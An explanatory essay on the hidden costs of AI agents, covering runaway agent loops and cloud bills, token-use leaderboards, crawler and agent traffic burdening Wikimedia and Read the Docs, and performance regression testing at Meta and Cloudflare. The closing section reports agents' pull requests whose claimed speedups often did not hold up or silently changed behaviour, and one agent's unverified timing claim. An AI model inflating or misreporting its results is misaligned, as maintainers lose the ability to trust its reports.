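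The claim that a loop caused the bill comes from PulseAugur's *AWS Bedrock user hit with $30K bill from Claude AI agent loop*, which attributes the bill to an agent's "recursive loop" while it was generating commercial software. A language model wrote that summary of The Register's article, so it is weak evidence for a technical cause. Speed introduces the case only as a reader trying out the model.

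The size of the bill doesn't show whether a fault caused it either. At the Sonnet price in the table, 240 runs of 200 turns would cost about $30,000 without caching. One programmer could reach that total in a month, at eight runs a day, by keeping a few agents busy on long tasks. Opus costs more per token, so fewer runs would be enough. With full caching, reaching the same total at the Sonnet price would take about 74 runs a day, and a fault would be a more likely explanation. An itemised bill that separated cached from uncached tokens would therefore help a lot in working out what happened.

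The charges averaged about $1,000 a day, an increase that may not look unusual in an account that already spends a lot on other services. InfoQ reports one practitioner's advice to set up anomaly detection for Bedrock alone instead of the account's total spending, which shortens the time before an alert.

### What a sample run leaves out

Teams usually try a large job on a small sample first. Suppose a team tests a matching program on 1,000 listings at one cent each. The trial costs $10, so nobody gives the expense further thought. At the same price, a full catalogue of 180 million listings would cost $1.8 million. These numbers are invented to reach Amazon's total, and the real number of listings and price per match are not public.

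The team could have predicted this total by multiplying the trial's price per listing by the number of listings. Such an estimate can still be too low if some costs appear only at full volume. For example, a service may start rejecting requests when too many arrive at once, and the team may then pay to repeat half-finished work.

A sample is much less useful for loops, because it may not contain one. Suppose one record in a million sends an agent into a $50,000 loop. A trial with 1,000 records has a 99.9% chance of missing it, and the team would need to test about three million records for a 95% chance of seeing it. Averaged over all the records, the loop adds five cents to the cost of each one. If a record normally costs one cent, the real average is six times the cost measured in a trial that misses the loop.

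Less extreme loops can distort a budget too. If 99 out of 100 tasks take ten turns and the other takes 200, the average cost at the uncached prices in the table is $1.82 a task, and the one long run accounts for 69% of the total. A trial with ten randomly chosen tasks has about a 90% chance of containing only short runs, in which case the team would expect to pay $0.57 a task, less than a third of the real average.

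The pass rate would not reveal the long run, which counts as an ordinary pass if the agent succeeds at turn 200 and lowers the score by one task if it fails. A developer may also limit the number of turns to keep the tests short. With a limit of 50, the test records at most $8.85 for a loop that could cost $125 or more in real use, where the limit may not apply. Developers can spot these loops more easily if they record the number of turns and the cost of the most expensive run as well as the average, and treat every run that reaches the limit as a possible loop.

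### Rankings that reward token use

Amazon ranked employees by their use of AI, which gave them a reason to use more tokens. PC Gamer's *Amazon bins an internal AI leaderboard for its Kiro employees* reported in May 2026, citing the Financial Times, that the ranking tracked use of Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, and that the company dropped it as costs rose. The Next Web adds that employees had inflated their token use to climb the ranking.

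Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI model in training raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Amazon's employees did much the same with their ranking. A ranking by tokens also favours the runs a company should want to avoid. With the numbers above, one run of 200 turns counts for as much as 220 runs of ten turns, whether or not it achieves anything. An employee who stops a stuck agent falls behind a colleague who lets it continue.

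A company that wants its staff to learn a new tool can reasonably track use at first, because it needs to know who has tried the tool and use is easy to count. Some executives go further and treat high spending as a good sign in itself. According to gentic.news, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, so it gains from this spending whether or not the work is useful. At the uncached prices in the table, an engineer could reach Huang's figure with eight runs of 200 turns every working day, without finishing any task. Tom's Hardware reports that Uber's chief technology officer saw no link between pushing staff to use more tokens and shipping successful products.

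Nothing in the published accounts connects the ranking to the $1.8 million matching job, but when a company praises high token use, it is harder for anyone to recognise a high bill as a problem. Amazon could instead compare teams by what they spend on each change or product that goes into use. It would first have to know what its projects cost, and a senior employee told the Financial Times that "it's difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs". TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are now working on real-time tracking of AI spending and automatic controls on AI use.

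## Automated traffic that Wikimedia and code hosts pay for

Amazon and the financial company paid for their own programs' mistakes, but when a program downloads pages from someone else's website, the site's owner pays for most of the work. The cost is then an externality. The best-documented case is the Wikimedia Foundation, the donor-funded non-profit that runs Wikipedia, Wikimedia Commons (a library of 144 million images, videos and other files) and Wikidata (a database of facts).

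### Growth in Wikimedia's traffic

The bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's images, videos and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, according to Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) of the Wikimedia Foundation in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*. They attribute the growth mainly to crawlers (programs that go through websites and copy their content) that were collecting images from Wikimedia Commons to train AI models.

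The extra traffic left less spare capacity for busy days. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. A few of its internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. If normal traffic on those connections had grown by the full 50%, the peak would have been about a sixth lower without that growth. Nobody has published whether that would have kept the connections from filling.

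In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation reports "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" and expects the change to last, but it gives no new bandwidth figure.

### Why crawlers cost more to serve than readers

Wikimedia serves about 25 billion page views a month from two primary data centres and five caching centres, according to Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. A request for an article goes to a caching centre near the reader, which sends its stored copy if it has one. Otherwise it forwards the request to a primary data centre, which looks up the page and returns it, and the caching centre stores a copy for the next reader.

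The primary data centre may have to handle only one request when a thousand people in one region read the same article within an hour, but it has to handle a thousand when a crawler reads a thousand articles that nobody else has opened lately.

A simple model shows how strongly this depends on a page's popularity. Suppose a caching centre keeps each copy for T days, and a page receives r requests a day at random times. After each trip to the primary data centre, an average of rT further requests use the stored copy before it expires. The fraction of requests that need the primary data centre is therefore

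1/(1 + rT).

If a cache keeps each copy of a page for one day, the site's main servers still have to handle about 0.1% of requests for a page that gets 1,000 requests a day, 50% for a page that gets one a day, and 97% for a page that gets one a month.

Readers can cause expensive traffic too. When the Catholic Church announced Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, people rushed to an article that editors kept changing, and each edit made the stored copies out of date. This surge affected a handful of articles, whereas a crawler may request millions of rarely read ones.

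While Wikimedia was moving some of its systems, Mueller and colleagues found that only a fraction of the requests reaching its primary data centres came from clients that ran the scripts embedded in a page, as a web browser does. At least 65% of this expensive traffic came from bots, which accounted for only about 35% of page views. If both percentages count requests in the same way, a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to reach a primary data centre.

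The 65% is bots' share of the most expensive traffic, not of Wikimedia's spending. It covers all bots and all of Wikimedia's infrastructure, including its bug tracker and code review platform. The figure may be too low, because some bots are designed to look like human readers. Heise's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia found a massive number of these when it re-examined several months of visits.

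### A $5,000 crawler at Read the Docs

Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, complained about the same kind of traffic in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024). Crawlers were repeatedly downloading large files, seemingly without basic checks against abuse. One crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped web pages in a month, which cost Read the Docs $5,000 in bandwidth charges (quoted in Willison, 2024).

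That works out to about 6.8 cents a gigabyte and an average speed of 225 megabits per second over 30 days. The charge depends on how much data is sent, so unlike Wikimedia's expensive page views, these downloads would have been costly even if the crawler had requested the site's most popular file every time.

### Crawlers, fetches for a question and agents

A crawler that gathers training data copies as much of a site as it can, including pages that people seldom read. A chatbot looking something up for a user usually needs only a few pages, and when many users ask about the same news, cached copies can serve most of the requests. A coding agent may download the same software packages every time it starts work in a new container. Caches can serve those downloads too, but someone still pays for the bandwidth.

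The figures from Wikimedia and Read the Docs are mostly about crawlers. MediaWiki, the site for the software behind Wikipedia, attributes most of the increase in Wikimedia's traffic to bots collecting training data. Neither organisation's figures separate out pages fetched for a user's question, and they don't measure repeated package downloads or builds by agents. Neither the 50% nor the 65% should be used as an estimate of what agents cost.

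In October 2026, Wikimedia announced that agents operated by OpenAI had made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of its pages and sent it hundreds of thousands of data queries, as Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Wikimedia said this traffic may have contributed in May to a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and programmers use to search Wikidata's facts. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

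The outage lasted nearly four days, and at its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The engineers' record, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), attributes the outage to "aggressive scrapers" without naming a company. The overloaded service also began to reject updates from Wikidata, so its answers became out of date. That delay triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata's main site, which also affected people who weren't using the query service.

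On Friday, May 8, the engineers limited the heaviest users, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had based the limits on a sample of one in every 128 web requests, which had missed a scraper. They found the scraper on Monday in the service's own logs, and timeouts returned to normal after they restricted it. They did not explain why the sample missed it, but the scraper may have spread its requests over many internet addresses. An address that sends 100 requests an hour appears in such a sample less than once an hour on average.

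According to Novaknown, Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI's agents were that scraper. If 500,000 queries had all arrived during the outage, they would have averaged only about 1.5 a second. Even that rate could matter, because a complicated query can take a database far longer than an ordinary page view. Wikimedia's totals don't show how much work each query required. The service was also fragile, since Novaknown reports that it depends on database software abandoned in 2018 and that scrapers had already taken it down in January. The agents could therefore have caused anywhere from almost none of the damage to most of it.

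### Why an agent's test does not show the cost

Suppose a coding agent starts each task in a new container and installs 200 megabytes of packages from a public registry, a site that distributes software for free. The code runs and the tests pass. The registry pays 1.4 cents for the download at Read the Docs' price per gigabyte. The agent waits 1.6 seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and that time costs its owner about 0.04 cents if the machine rents for $1 an hour. Cloud companies generally don't charge for incoming data, so the download doesn't appear on the owner's bill.

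Now suppose that 500 companies each run 20 of these agents, and each agent does 50 tasks a day.

| | Downloads per day | Registry's cost per day | Agent owners' cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 200 MB | 1.4 cents | 0.04 cents |
| One company (1,000 tasks) | 200 GB | $13.70 | $0.44 |
| All 500 companies (500,000 tasks) | 100 TB | $6,850 | $222 |

The registry pays $2.5 million a year, although no company is responsible for more than $5,000 of it. A large registry may pay much less per gigabyte, or a donor may bear the cost of its bandwidth. No single agent does noticeable harm here, unlike the DN42 agent, whose proposed scan could have overloaded other people's connections on its own. A test of one agent would therefore miss the problem even if the tester could see the registry's accounts.

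Petrillo and Müller found that large companies don't always know how much traffic they send to Wikimedia, and that several of their teams may take the same data.

### Caching by the agent's owner

If each company in the example kept its own copy of the packages and refreshed it once a day, the 500 companies together would download 100 gigabytes a day instead of 100 terabytes. The registry's cost would fall from $6,850 a day to $6.85.

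But each company would save only about 44 cents a day. If an engineer's time to set up the cache costs $500, the company would need more than three years to recover the money, while the registry would save that much from the company's cache in about five weeks. Developers of agent software could solve much of this problem by including a cache that works by default, so companies don't have to build their own.

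Packages suit caching because a published version normally doesn't change. Wikipedia articles do change, so an agent with a stored copy needs to check whether the copy is still current. Caching does little to reduce traffic from a crawler that reads every page once.

### Rate limits

A rate limit lets a site's owner reduce the load without anyone else's cooperation. In March 2026, Wikimedia announced limits on requests to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs fetch its data. *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) reports that about 33% of these requests came from unidentified senders. Under the new rules, anonymous programs get low limits, programs that identify themselves get higher ones, and bots that Wikimedia's volunteer communities have approved are exempt.

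Limiting the number of requests may do little to limit how much data a crawler downloads. Read the Docs now welcomes agents but asks automated visitors to make fewer than four requests a second and download no more than one zip file a second. A crawler that downloaded a 28-megabyte zip file every second would stay within these limits and still take about 73 terabytes in a month, as much as the crawler that cost $5,000.

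Wikimedia also asks bots to download media files at no more than 25 megabits per second, which allows about eight terabytes a month. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor who commented on the article by Mueller and colleagues, asked what this would mean for the "right to fork", the principle that anyone may copy Wikimedia's content and start a separate site. Copying the 144 million files on Commons at that speed would take nearly six years, assuming they average four megabytes each.

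Rate limits can also affect the wrong people. According to MediaWiki, scrapers increasingly send their requests through household internet connections, so measures against them may affect ordinary readers. Novaknown reports that the limits during the May outage affected legitimate users, and that an emergency block in January rejected someone whose program made two requests an hour. Tori Noble argues on Techdirt that journalists, researchers and archives depend on automated access, though she accepts that AI bots can slow websites or take them offline. This dependence is a good reason not to block all automated visitors, but a weaker objection to Wikimedia's API rules, which let people with legitimate needs ask for more access.

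Asking programs to identify themselves can also make caching harder. Wikimedia used to advise bots to stay logged out so that it could answer more of their requests from stored copies. It now encourages them to log in so that it can tell them apart. Tweed expects this to have little effect at current levels of use, and says Wikimedia will work on caching for logged-in requests.

### Bulk copies

Wikimedia offers its text as large downloadable files, which are much cheaper to serve than millions of separate page requests. Willison (2025) therefore argues there is "really no excuse for crawling Wikipedia".

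HaeB points out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk copy of Commons' media files for over a decade, even though demand for those files drove the growth in bandwidth. Anyone who wanted a full, current set had to request the files individually. Birgit Mueller, who co-wrote the article, replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia already offers in bulk, probably because companies prefer one tool that works on every website. A bulk copy of Commons would therefore help researchers and considerate developers, but much of the crawling would probably continue.

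An agent that needs a single fact has even less reason to download a bulk copy. If a compressed copy of Wikipedia is 20 gigabytes and a page is 100 kilobytes, downloading the copy saves bandwidth only for someone who needs more than 200,000 pages.

An intermediary could download the copy once and answer requests from many agents. EFF, a digital rights group, suggests specialised data providers so that AI companies don't each have to scrape every site. Firecrawl, which supplies web data to agents, already works with Wikimedia's commercial service, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Firecrawl Partnership*. Such a provider reduces a website's traffic and costs only if it reuses what it has fetched instead of requesting the page again for each customer.

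### Charging for access

Wikimedia Enterprise sells fast, high-volume access to Wikimedia's content. Its customers include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* reports. Small users can avoid paying, since free accounts include 50,000 on-demand requests and 30 bulk downloads a month.

Charging requesters gives them a reason to care about the cost. If the registry in the earlier example charged each company the 6.8 cents a gigabyte it pays, a company without a cache would spend about $5,000 a year on downloads. The $500 cache would pay for itself in about five weeks instead of three years.

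*Mining the commons*, an essay on Wikimedia's deals, acknowledges that they can look like overdue cost recovery but also compares them to enclosure, the historical fencing-off of shared land for private gain. Wikimedia staff members Petrillo and Müller share part of this concern, writing that putting Wikipedia behind a wall would go against its mission. The comparison seems premature because companies currently pay for a better service while everyone can still read and copy the content for free. It would be more convincing if Wikimedia tightened its free limits to increase sales.

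A company that can scrape the site unnoticed has less reason to pay for access. It may still pay, though, because the paid service is faster and easier to use.

### Counting outside requests in benchmarks

A benchmark could route an agent's internet traffic through a program that records how many requests the agent sends to each site and how much data it receives. This would distinguish an agent that downloads five megabytes to solve a task from one that downloads five gigabytes.

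The number of requests is only a rough guide to the cost, because a popular article, a rarely read one and a complicated Wikidata query each count as one request but require very different amounts of work. Counting bytes would help with package downloads, but a query that occupies a database for a minute may return only a few lines. The benchmark could also record how long each response takes, although a slow response may just mean the site is busy with other users.

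A penalty for every request could also teach agents to guess instead of looking things up, and a wrong guess may do more harm than the request. It would be safer to report total traffic beside the score and penalise only repeated downloads of the same unchanged file.

Even then, a benchmark that examines each task separately would miss the problem in the package example, because each container downloads each package only once and the repetition happens across tasks. A developer could expose it by running the same task twice, with storage that persists between runs, and measuring how much the agent downloads the second time. With a working cache, the second run should download almost nothing. If it downloads another 200 megabytes, the developer can multiply that by the expected number of tasks to estimate how much traffic the registry will have to pay for.

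## Performance regression testing, from single changes to Meta's servers

Someone else pays for excess downloads, but developers can measure slow code in their own program before they release it. They run the old and new versions on the same work and compare the time, memory or processor use. A performance regression is a change that makes the program run slower or use more resources while its results stay correct.

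### Testing a single change

Suppose a developer edits the function that lists a shop's orders. To test its speed, they need a workload, which is a program or stream of requests used to measure speed or resource use. Listing ten orders would finish too quickly to separate good code from bad. Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *PerfArena* when they built a public ranking of AI models by the speed of their code. They started with 1,973 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise. They dropped exercises whose typical solution ran in under 10 milliseconds, or whose fast and slow solutions differed by less than that, and eventually kept 99 with wide relative gaps between fast and slow solutions. For each exercise they also kept the input that used the most energy, since the heaviest input fully exposes a program's inefficiency.

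The developer then times both versions on the same machine, preferably in random order so that a busy period affects both. The developer often discards the first runs, because many languages optimise a program while it runs. For the LeetCode exercises, PerfArena uses 30% of each program's allotted time to warm up.

Identical code takes a different time on every run. Rua and colleagues timed each program seven times on a machine that did nothing else, and the standard deviation was typically 1.3% of the average for the exercises and 2.8% for larger programs. LeetCode's own servers were much noisier. When the researchers submitted the same program five times, the longest time was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. Cloud machines can be noisier still. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Laaber and colleagues in which the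 variation ranged from 0.03% to over 100%, depending on the program and the type of machine. A 10% slowdown was detectable only when both versions ran on the same machine in random order.

Next, the developer checks whether the difference is larger than noise alone would produce. A statistical test calculates the probability that two equally fast versions would differ by at least that much by chance. Engineers usually call a difference significant if that probability is below 5%.

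Someone then has to find the change that caused the slowdown. If a team tests once a night and 64 changes arrived that day, it can test the version halfway through those changes, keep the half that contains the slowdown, and repeat. This takes six more tests, but an error in any of them leads to the wrong change. If each test has an 80% chance of being right, all six are right only 26% of the time.

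### From microbenchmarks to production monitoring

A microbenchmark times one small piece of code, such as the order function, by itself. Developers can run it on every change, but it doesn't measure how often the rest of the program calls that function. A 20% slowdown hardly matters if the service spends 0.01% of its time in the function. But if new code calls the function a hundred times as often, the service spends far more time in it, even though the microbenchmark result stays the same.

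A load test covers the whole service, including the queues that a microbenchmark misses. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta uses a tool called Kraken to find the highest rate of requests that one server can handle. If that rate drops, the service needs more servers to serve the same users.

Invented requests may differ from real ones, so another Meta system, ServiceLab, tests suspect changes by replaying recorded live traffic (*Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta*, 2022). Chow, Wang and colleagues report in *ServiceLab* that the system detects regressions as small as 0.01%.

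In a gradual release, or canary release, a team gives the new version to a few users and compares the servers running it with the rest. The requests are real, and the team can withdraw the version before it affects everyone. But a release that receives 1% of the traffic takes 100 times as long as a full release to collect the same number of measurements.

Production monitoring measures the service's performance after everyone has the new version. Meta's *Preventing performance regressions with Health Compass and Incident Tracker* calls production data the "source of truth" but adds that a regression found there has already affected many people. By then, engineers may also have built other changes on top of the faulty one, which makes it harder to remove. Meta uses several of these methods together because its code checkers and performance tests don't catch every regression before release.

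### How many runs a small slowdown needs

Suppose the order function takes 200 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 milliseconds, or 5% of the average. The new version takes 202 milliseconds, a slowdown (δ) of 1%. If the developer runs each version n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which measures how much that difference varies by chance. With ten runs of each version, the standard error is 4.5 milliseconds, more than twice the slowdown, so the test will usually miss it.

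To count as significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference also varies around the true one. For 80% of experiments to pass that threshold, the true slowdown must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)² runs of each version.

The table applies this formula with 5% noise. The last column assumes that each run takes ten seconds on a single machine.

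| Slowdown | Runs of each version | Time for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 80 seconds |
| 5% | 16 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 392 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 39,200 | 9 days |
| 0.005% | 15.7 million | 10 years |

The formula assumes the runs are independent. It is also too optimistic for the smallest numbers in the table, because four runs are too few to estimate the noise well.

Reducing the noise is often more efficient than adding runs. With PerfArena's 1.3% noise instead of 5%, detecting a 1% slowdown takes 27 runs of each version instead of 392.

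Testing many changes also produces false alarms. If a company tests 1,000 harmless changes a day at the 5% significance level, about 25 will look like slowdowns and another 25 like improvements. Lowering the level to 0.01% reduces the false slowdowns to about one every 20 days, but takes 2.9 times as many runs.

### How FBDetect finds a 0.005% regression

Few companies would care about a 0.005% slowdown, but on half a million servers it wastes the equivalent of 25 servers. Meta's FrontFaaS platform, which runs PHP code, uses more than half a million. Yoon and colleagues report about 800 regressions a year on their serverless platform. About a tenth of these raise processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together they would have wasted around 4,000 servers. The estimate is plausible, since 80 regressions of that size on half a million servers would waste between 2,000 and 4,000.

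FBDetect looks for such regressions in production by monitoring about 800,000 time series (repeated measurements of quantities such as processor use, memory and response time) across hundreds of services. Meta has enough servers to collect 15.7 million measurements, but the servers differ in age and handle different requests, so the measurements are noisy. Yoon and colleagues estimate that collecting enough data would take weeks to years if they relied on the number of servers alone.

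Meta detects small regressions mainly by measuring individual functions instead of whole services. Each server periodically records a stack trace, a list of the functions it is running at that moment. If a function appears in 8 out of 100 traces, it accounts for about 8% of the service's processor time, including time spent in functions it calls. If a function normally accounts for 0.1% of the total and a change adds 0.005% of the total to it, the function's use rises by 5%, which is much easier to detect than a 0.005% rise across the whole service.

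In a simplified model where a service consists of k independent functions that vary equally, each function has only 1/k of the service's variance. A regression in one function adds as much processor time to that function as to the whole service, so detecting it at the function level takes k times fewer measurements. In a simulation with 1,000 functions, the researchers could detect the regression with data from 50,000 servers instead of 50 million. Real functions are neither equal nor independent, but Yoon and colleagues report that FBDetect's methods reduce the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000. That would reduce the 15.7 million measurements in the table to between about 1,600 and 157,000.

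FrontFaaS records about one trace per server per minute, so half a million servers produce 120 million traces in four hours. A function that accounts for 0.1% of processor time appears in about 120,000 of them. If the traces are independent, that count typically varies by about 350 by chance, while a regression that adds 0.005% of total processor time raises it by 6,000.

Smaller services can also use the method, with a higher threshold. Meta's billing service, Invoicer, runs on 16 servers and records a trace on each server every second. FBDetect can find regressions of 0.5% there.

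### Filtering out false alarms

With this much data, random variation is a smaller problem than real changes that aren't regressions. For example, processor use rises when servers take over a failed server's work, or when more people are awake. To find small regressions in FrontFaaS, FBDetect compares four hours of data with the previous ten days, then uses another six hours to check whether the change lasts.

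The table shows how many of one month's sudden changes in FrontFaaS remained after each filter. The later counts are approximate, calculated from the ratios that Yoon and colleagues published.

| Step | What it removes | Changes left |
|---|---|---|
| Detect sudden changes | Nothing yet | 3.96 million |
| Check whether the change lasts | Brief disturbances | 10,850 |
| Check for regular patterns | Daily and other cycles | 8,460 |
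| Apply a minimum size | Changes below the threshold | 5,150 |
| Merge repeated detections | The same regression in overlapping time windows | 4,600 |
| Group similar functions | Several effects of one code change | 1,120 |
| Check for moved work | Code that moved between functions | 650 |
| Compare the remaining groups | The same cause in other measurements | 210 |

Measuring functions separately can produce false reports of regressions. If a developer moves code from one function to another, the second function uses more processor time even though the total stays the same. FBDetect therefore checks a larger group, such as all the functions that call the second one, and drops the report if the group's total has barely changed.

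FBDetect then looks for the code change responsible. In an example from the paper, a function's share of the traces rises from 9% to 14%. A recent change edited two other functions, and the share of traces containing the first function together with either of those two rises from 7% to 11%. That increase accounts for four of the five added percentage points, so the change is a likely cause. FBDetect also compares the timing and wording of recent changes with the regression.

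### What FBDetect caught and missed

FBDetect reported 217 regressions in FrontFaaS during the month. Developers judged 49 of them real and 21 false alarms, mostly caused by work that had moved. They marked another 123 as resolved without recording whether the regression was real, and did not act on the other 24. The false-alarm rate is 30% among the reports with a recorded verdict, but two-thirds of the reports have no verdict. Yoon and colleagues argue that false alarms are not a major burden, because FrontFaaS has tens of thousands of developers and each receives a report only about once every four years.

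FBDetect suggested a cause for 75 of the 217 regressions, and developers confirmed that the right change was among its top three suggestions in 71 of those cases. The developers themselves found causes for only six of the other 142. Many regressions have no single cause, for example when a new feature consists of many changes and needs more processor time.

To look for missed regressions, the researchers examined the four performance incidents that FrontFaaS recorded in 2023. FBDetect had detected two, but developers did not respond in time. In the third, a developer had not connected the relevant measurement to FBDetect, and the fourth was a capacity problem that no code change had caused. This is good evidence that FBDetect catches large regressions. But a missed 0.005% regression would probably not cause an incident, so nobody knows how many regressions of that size it misses.

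Meta (2026) wrote in April that FBDetect catches thousands of regressions a week and that an AI agent, AI Regression Solver, now helps to repair them. Previously, engineers often withdrew the faulty change, which slowed development, or ignored the regression, which left Meta paying for extra servers. The agent reads the responsible change, writes a fix and sends it to the change's author for review. If a change makes a program write too many log entries, for instance, the agent can edit the program to record only a sample. FBDetect still finds the responsible change mainly with older methods, such as matching the affected functions with recent edits.

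Meta says its AI tools can cut about ten hours of investigation to 30 minutes, and that its wider efficiency programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power. The power figure includes savings made without AI, and neither figure measures how often developers accept the agent's fixes or how much processor time those fixes save. FBDetect could measure the processor time saved by checking the same function again after each fix.

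### Cloudflare's repeated API call

Some regressions are easy to detect without statistics. On September 12, 2025, customers of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, lost access to its dashboard and several of its APIs for about an hour. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a bug that made the dashboard repeatedly call the company's internal Tenant Service.

The dashboard uses React, a library for building web pages. React's useEffect feature reruns a piece of code whenever an item on a list of dependencies changes. Cloudflare's programmers had included in that list an object that the page recreated at every update. React checks whether the object is the same one as before, not whether its contents are the same, so it treated each copy as a change and repeated the call.

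The Tenant Service helps authorise other API requests, so those requests began to fail when it became overloaded. Lianza and Madruga explain in *A deep dive into Cloudflare’s September 12, 2025 dashboard and API outage* that an update to the service at the same time made the problem worse. Cloudflare gave the service more resources and temporarily limited the rate of requests. Customers' websites could deliver cached files throughout.

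This dashboard could easily pass a functional test, because repeated calls return the same correct answer and the page looks right. A developer could have caught the bug by loading the page once and counting its requests. The machine's speed hardly affects the count, so it doesn't take hundreds of runs to see that the page makes twenty requests instead of one. Counting also works for database queries. It misses regressions in which the number of calls stays the same but each call takes longer, so developers still need to measure timing.

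The bug is an ordinary programming mistake that a human or an AI agent could make. It isn't evidence of whether AI-written code has more regressions overall.

### Is AI-written code slower when nobody asks for speed?

The most detailed comparison with human solutions is by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Performance analysis of AI-generated code* (*Empirical Software Engineering*). They tested GitHub Copilot, Copilot Chat, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder on short programming tasks. For the main comparison, they gave the assistants a description of each function and did not ask for fast code.

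The researchers kept only the programs that passed the functional tests, then compared the Python programs with human reference solutions. They ran each program 11 times and discarded the first run. A program counted as slower if the difference was statistically significant and the effect size, measured by Cliff's delta, was at least medium. The table gives the share of correct programs that were slower than the reference.

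| Assistant | HumanEval | MBPP | EvalPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 38 of 134 (28%) | 142 of 856 (17%) | 74 of 103 (72%) |
| CodeLlama | 14 of 110 (13%) | 113 of 723 (16%) | 72 of 97 (74%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 27 of 84 (32%) | 115 of 815 (14%) | 70 of 91 (77%) |
| Copilot Chat | 50 of 151 (33%) | 393 of 828 (47%) | 82 of 109 (75%) |

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of general programming tasks, while EvalPerf uses inputs that require a lot of computation. One HumanEval task asks for the prime factors of a number. All four assistants wrote programs that may try every divisor up to the number itself, while the human solution stops near the square root. All of these programs finish almost instantly on small numbers, but for a prime close to a billion, the assistants' programs take about a billion steps and the human solution takes about 32,000.

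The high EvalPerf figures may also reflect a harder comparison. EvalPerf has several reference solutions for each task, and the researchers chose the one with the highest efficiency score. Most human programmers would probably also lose to the best of several solutions.

The lower figures don't show that AI-written code is slower on average. If two equally good programmers solved the same tasks, each would be slower on up to half of them. Cliff's delta measures how consistently one program is slower, not by how much, so a program that is 1% slower on every run gets the maximum score. Some of these differences may be too small to matter. In one of the study's examples, the slower function and its test together took 68 microseconds.

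Prompting Copilot to write faster code gave mixed results. Showing it pairs of slow and fast programs reduced the number of slower programs it generated on 699 MBPP tasks from 127 to 55, but on 96 EvalPerf tasks the number rose slightly, from 67 to 69. Telling it to reason about performance step by step raised the MBPP number from 127 to 229.

These results are a weak guide to current agents. CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder date from 2023, and the study used small versions with about seven billion parameters. Copilot Chat used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The assistants also wrote single functions, whereas an agent can run its code, measure it and try again.

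### Differences between current models

PerfArena, by Rua and colleagues, covers newer models but has no human solutions. It measured 9,455 correct programs written by 13 models in seven languages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code overall. On tasks that both Astra and another model solved, the other model's programs took on average 1.1 to 1.6 times as long for the LeetCode exercises and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long for ten larger programs.

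Pass rates hardly reflect these differences. Grok 4.6 passed 98.4% of the exercises and GPT-6 Astra 99.7%, but Grok's correct programs took 1.61 times as long to run. The exercises are public, so all the models may have memorised fast solutions, and their code for new problems could be less efficient.

The run cost of writing the code was no better guide to the product cost of using it. Claude Fable 5.1 cost 2.6 times as much per correct exercise as GPT-6 Astra but did not write faster code. A cheaper model can also cost more overall. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about a tenth of a cent per correct exercise and GPT-6 Astra about 1.1 cents, but Luna's code took 1.23 times as long to run. If a machine costs $1 an hour, Luna's one-cent saving is gone by the time Astra's code would have run for about 2.6 minutes in total. Code on a busy website could reach that point on its first day, though code that runs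 only once may never reach it.

### Agents' pull requests

Research on agents' work in real projects has mostly examined changes meant to improve speed. Qi and colleagues searched 71,677 pull requests by agents and found 1,262 fixes for performance problems in 582 projects. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes they had reached a decision on. Only 11% of all fixes included a performance test or benchmark.

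The researchers then ran 30 of the merged fixes themselves. Eighteen met their standard for delivering the improvement the agent had claimed, three improved speed by less than that, and nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the existing tests did not cover. The sample is small and includes only fixes that changed a test, so it may not represent the rest.

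In one pull request, the agent Devin reported cutting the time to find free appointments in a scheduling program from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change after 1.1 hours, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. Devin also added a performance test, which a maintainer tightened to fail if the search takes more than one second. If the search takes 70 milliseconds in that test, it could become about 14 times slower before the test fails. A generous limit avoids false alarms on busy machines, but it catches only large regressions.

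*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares agents' performance changes with human ones. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the human ones. The median agent change was also larger, at 130.5 changed lines versus 81. But merge rates depend partly on trust. Qi and colleagues found that an agent's record in a project predicted acceptance better than most features of the fix, so a lower merge rate isn't evidence of slower code.

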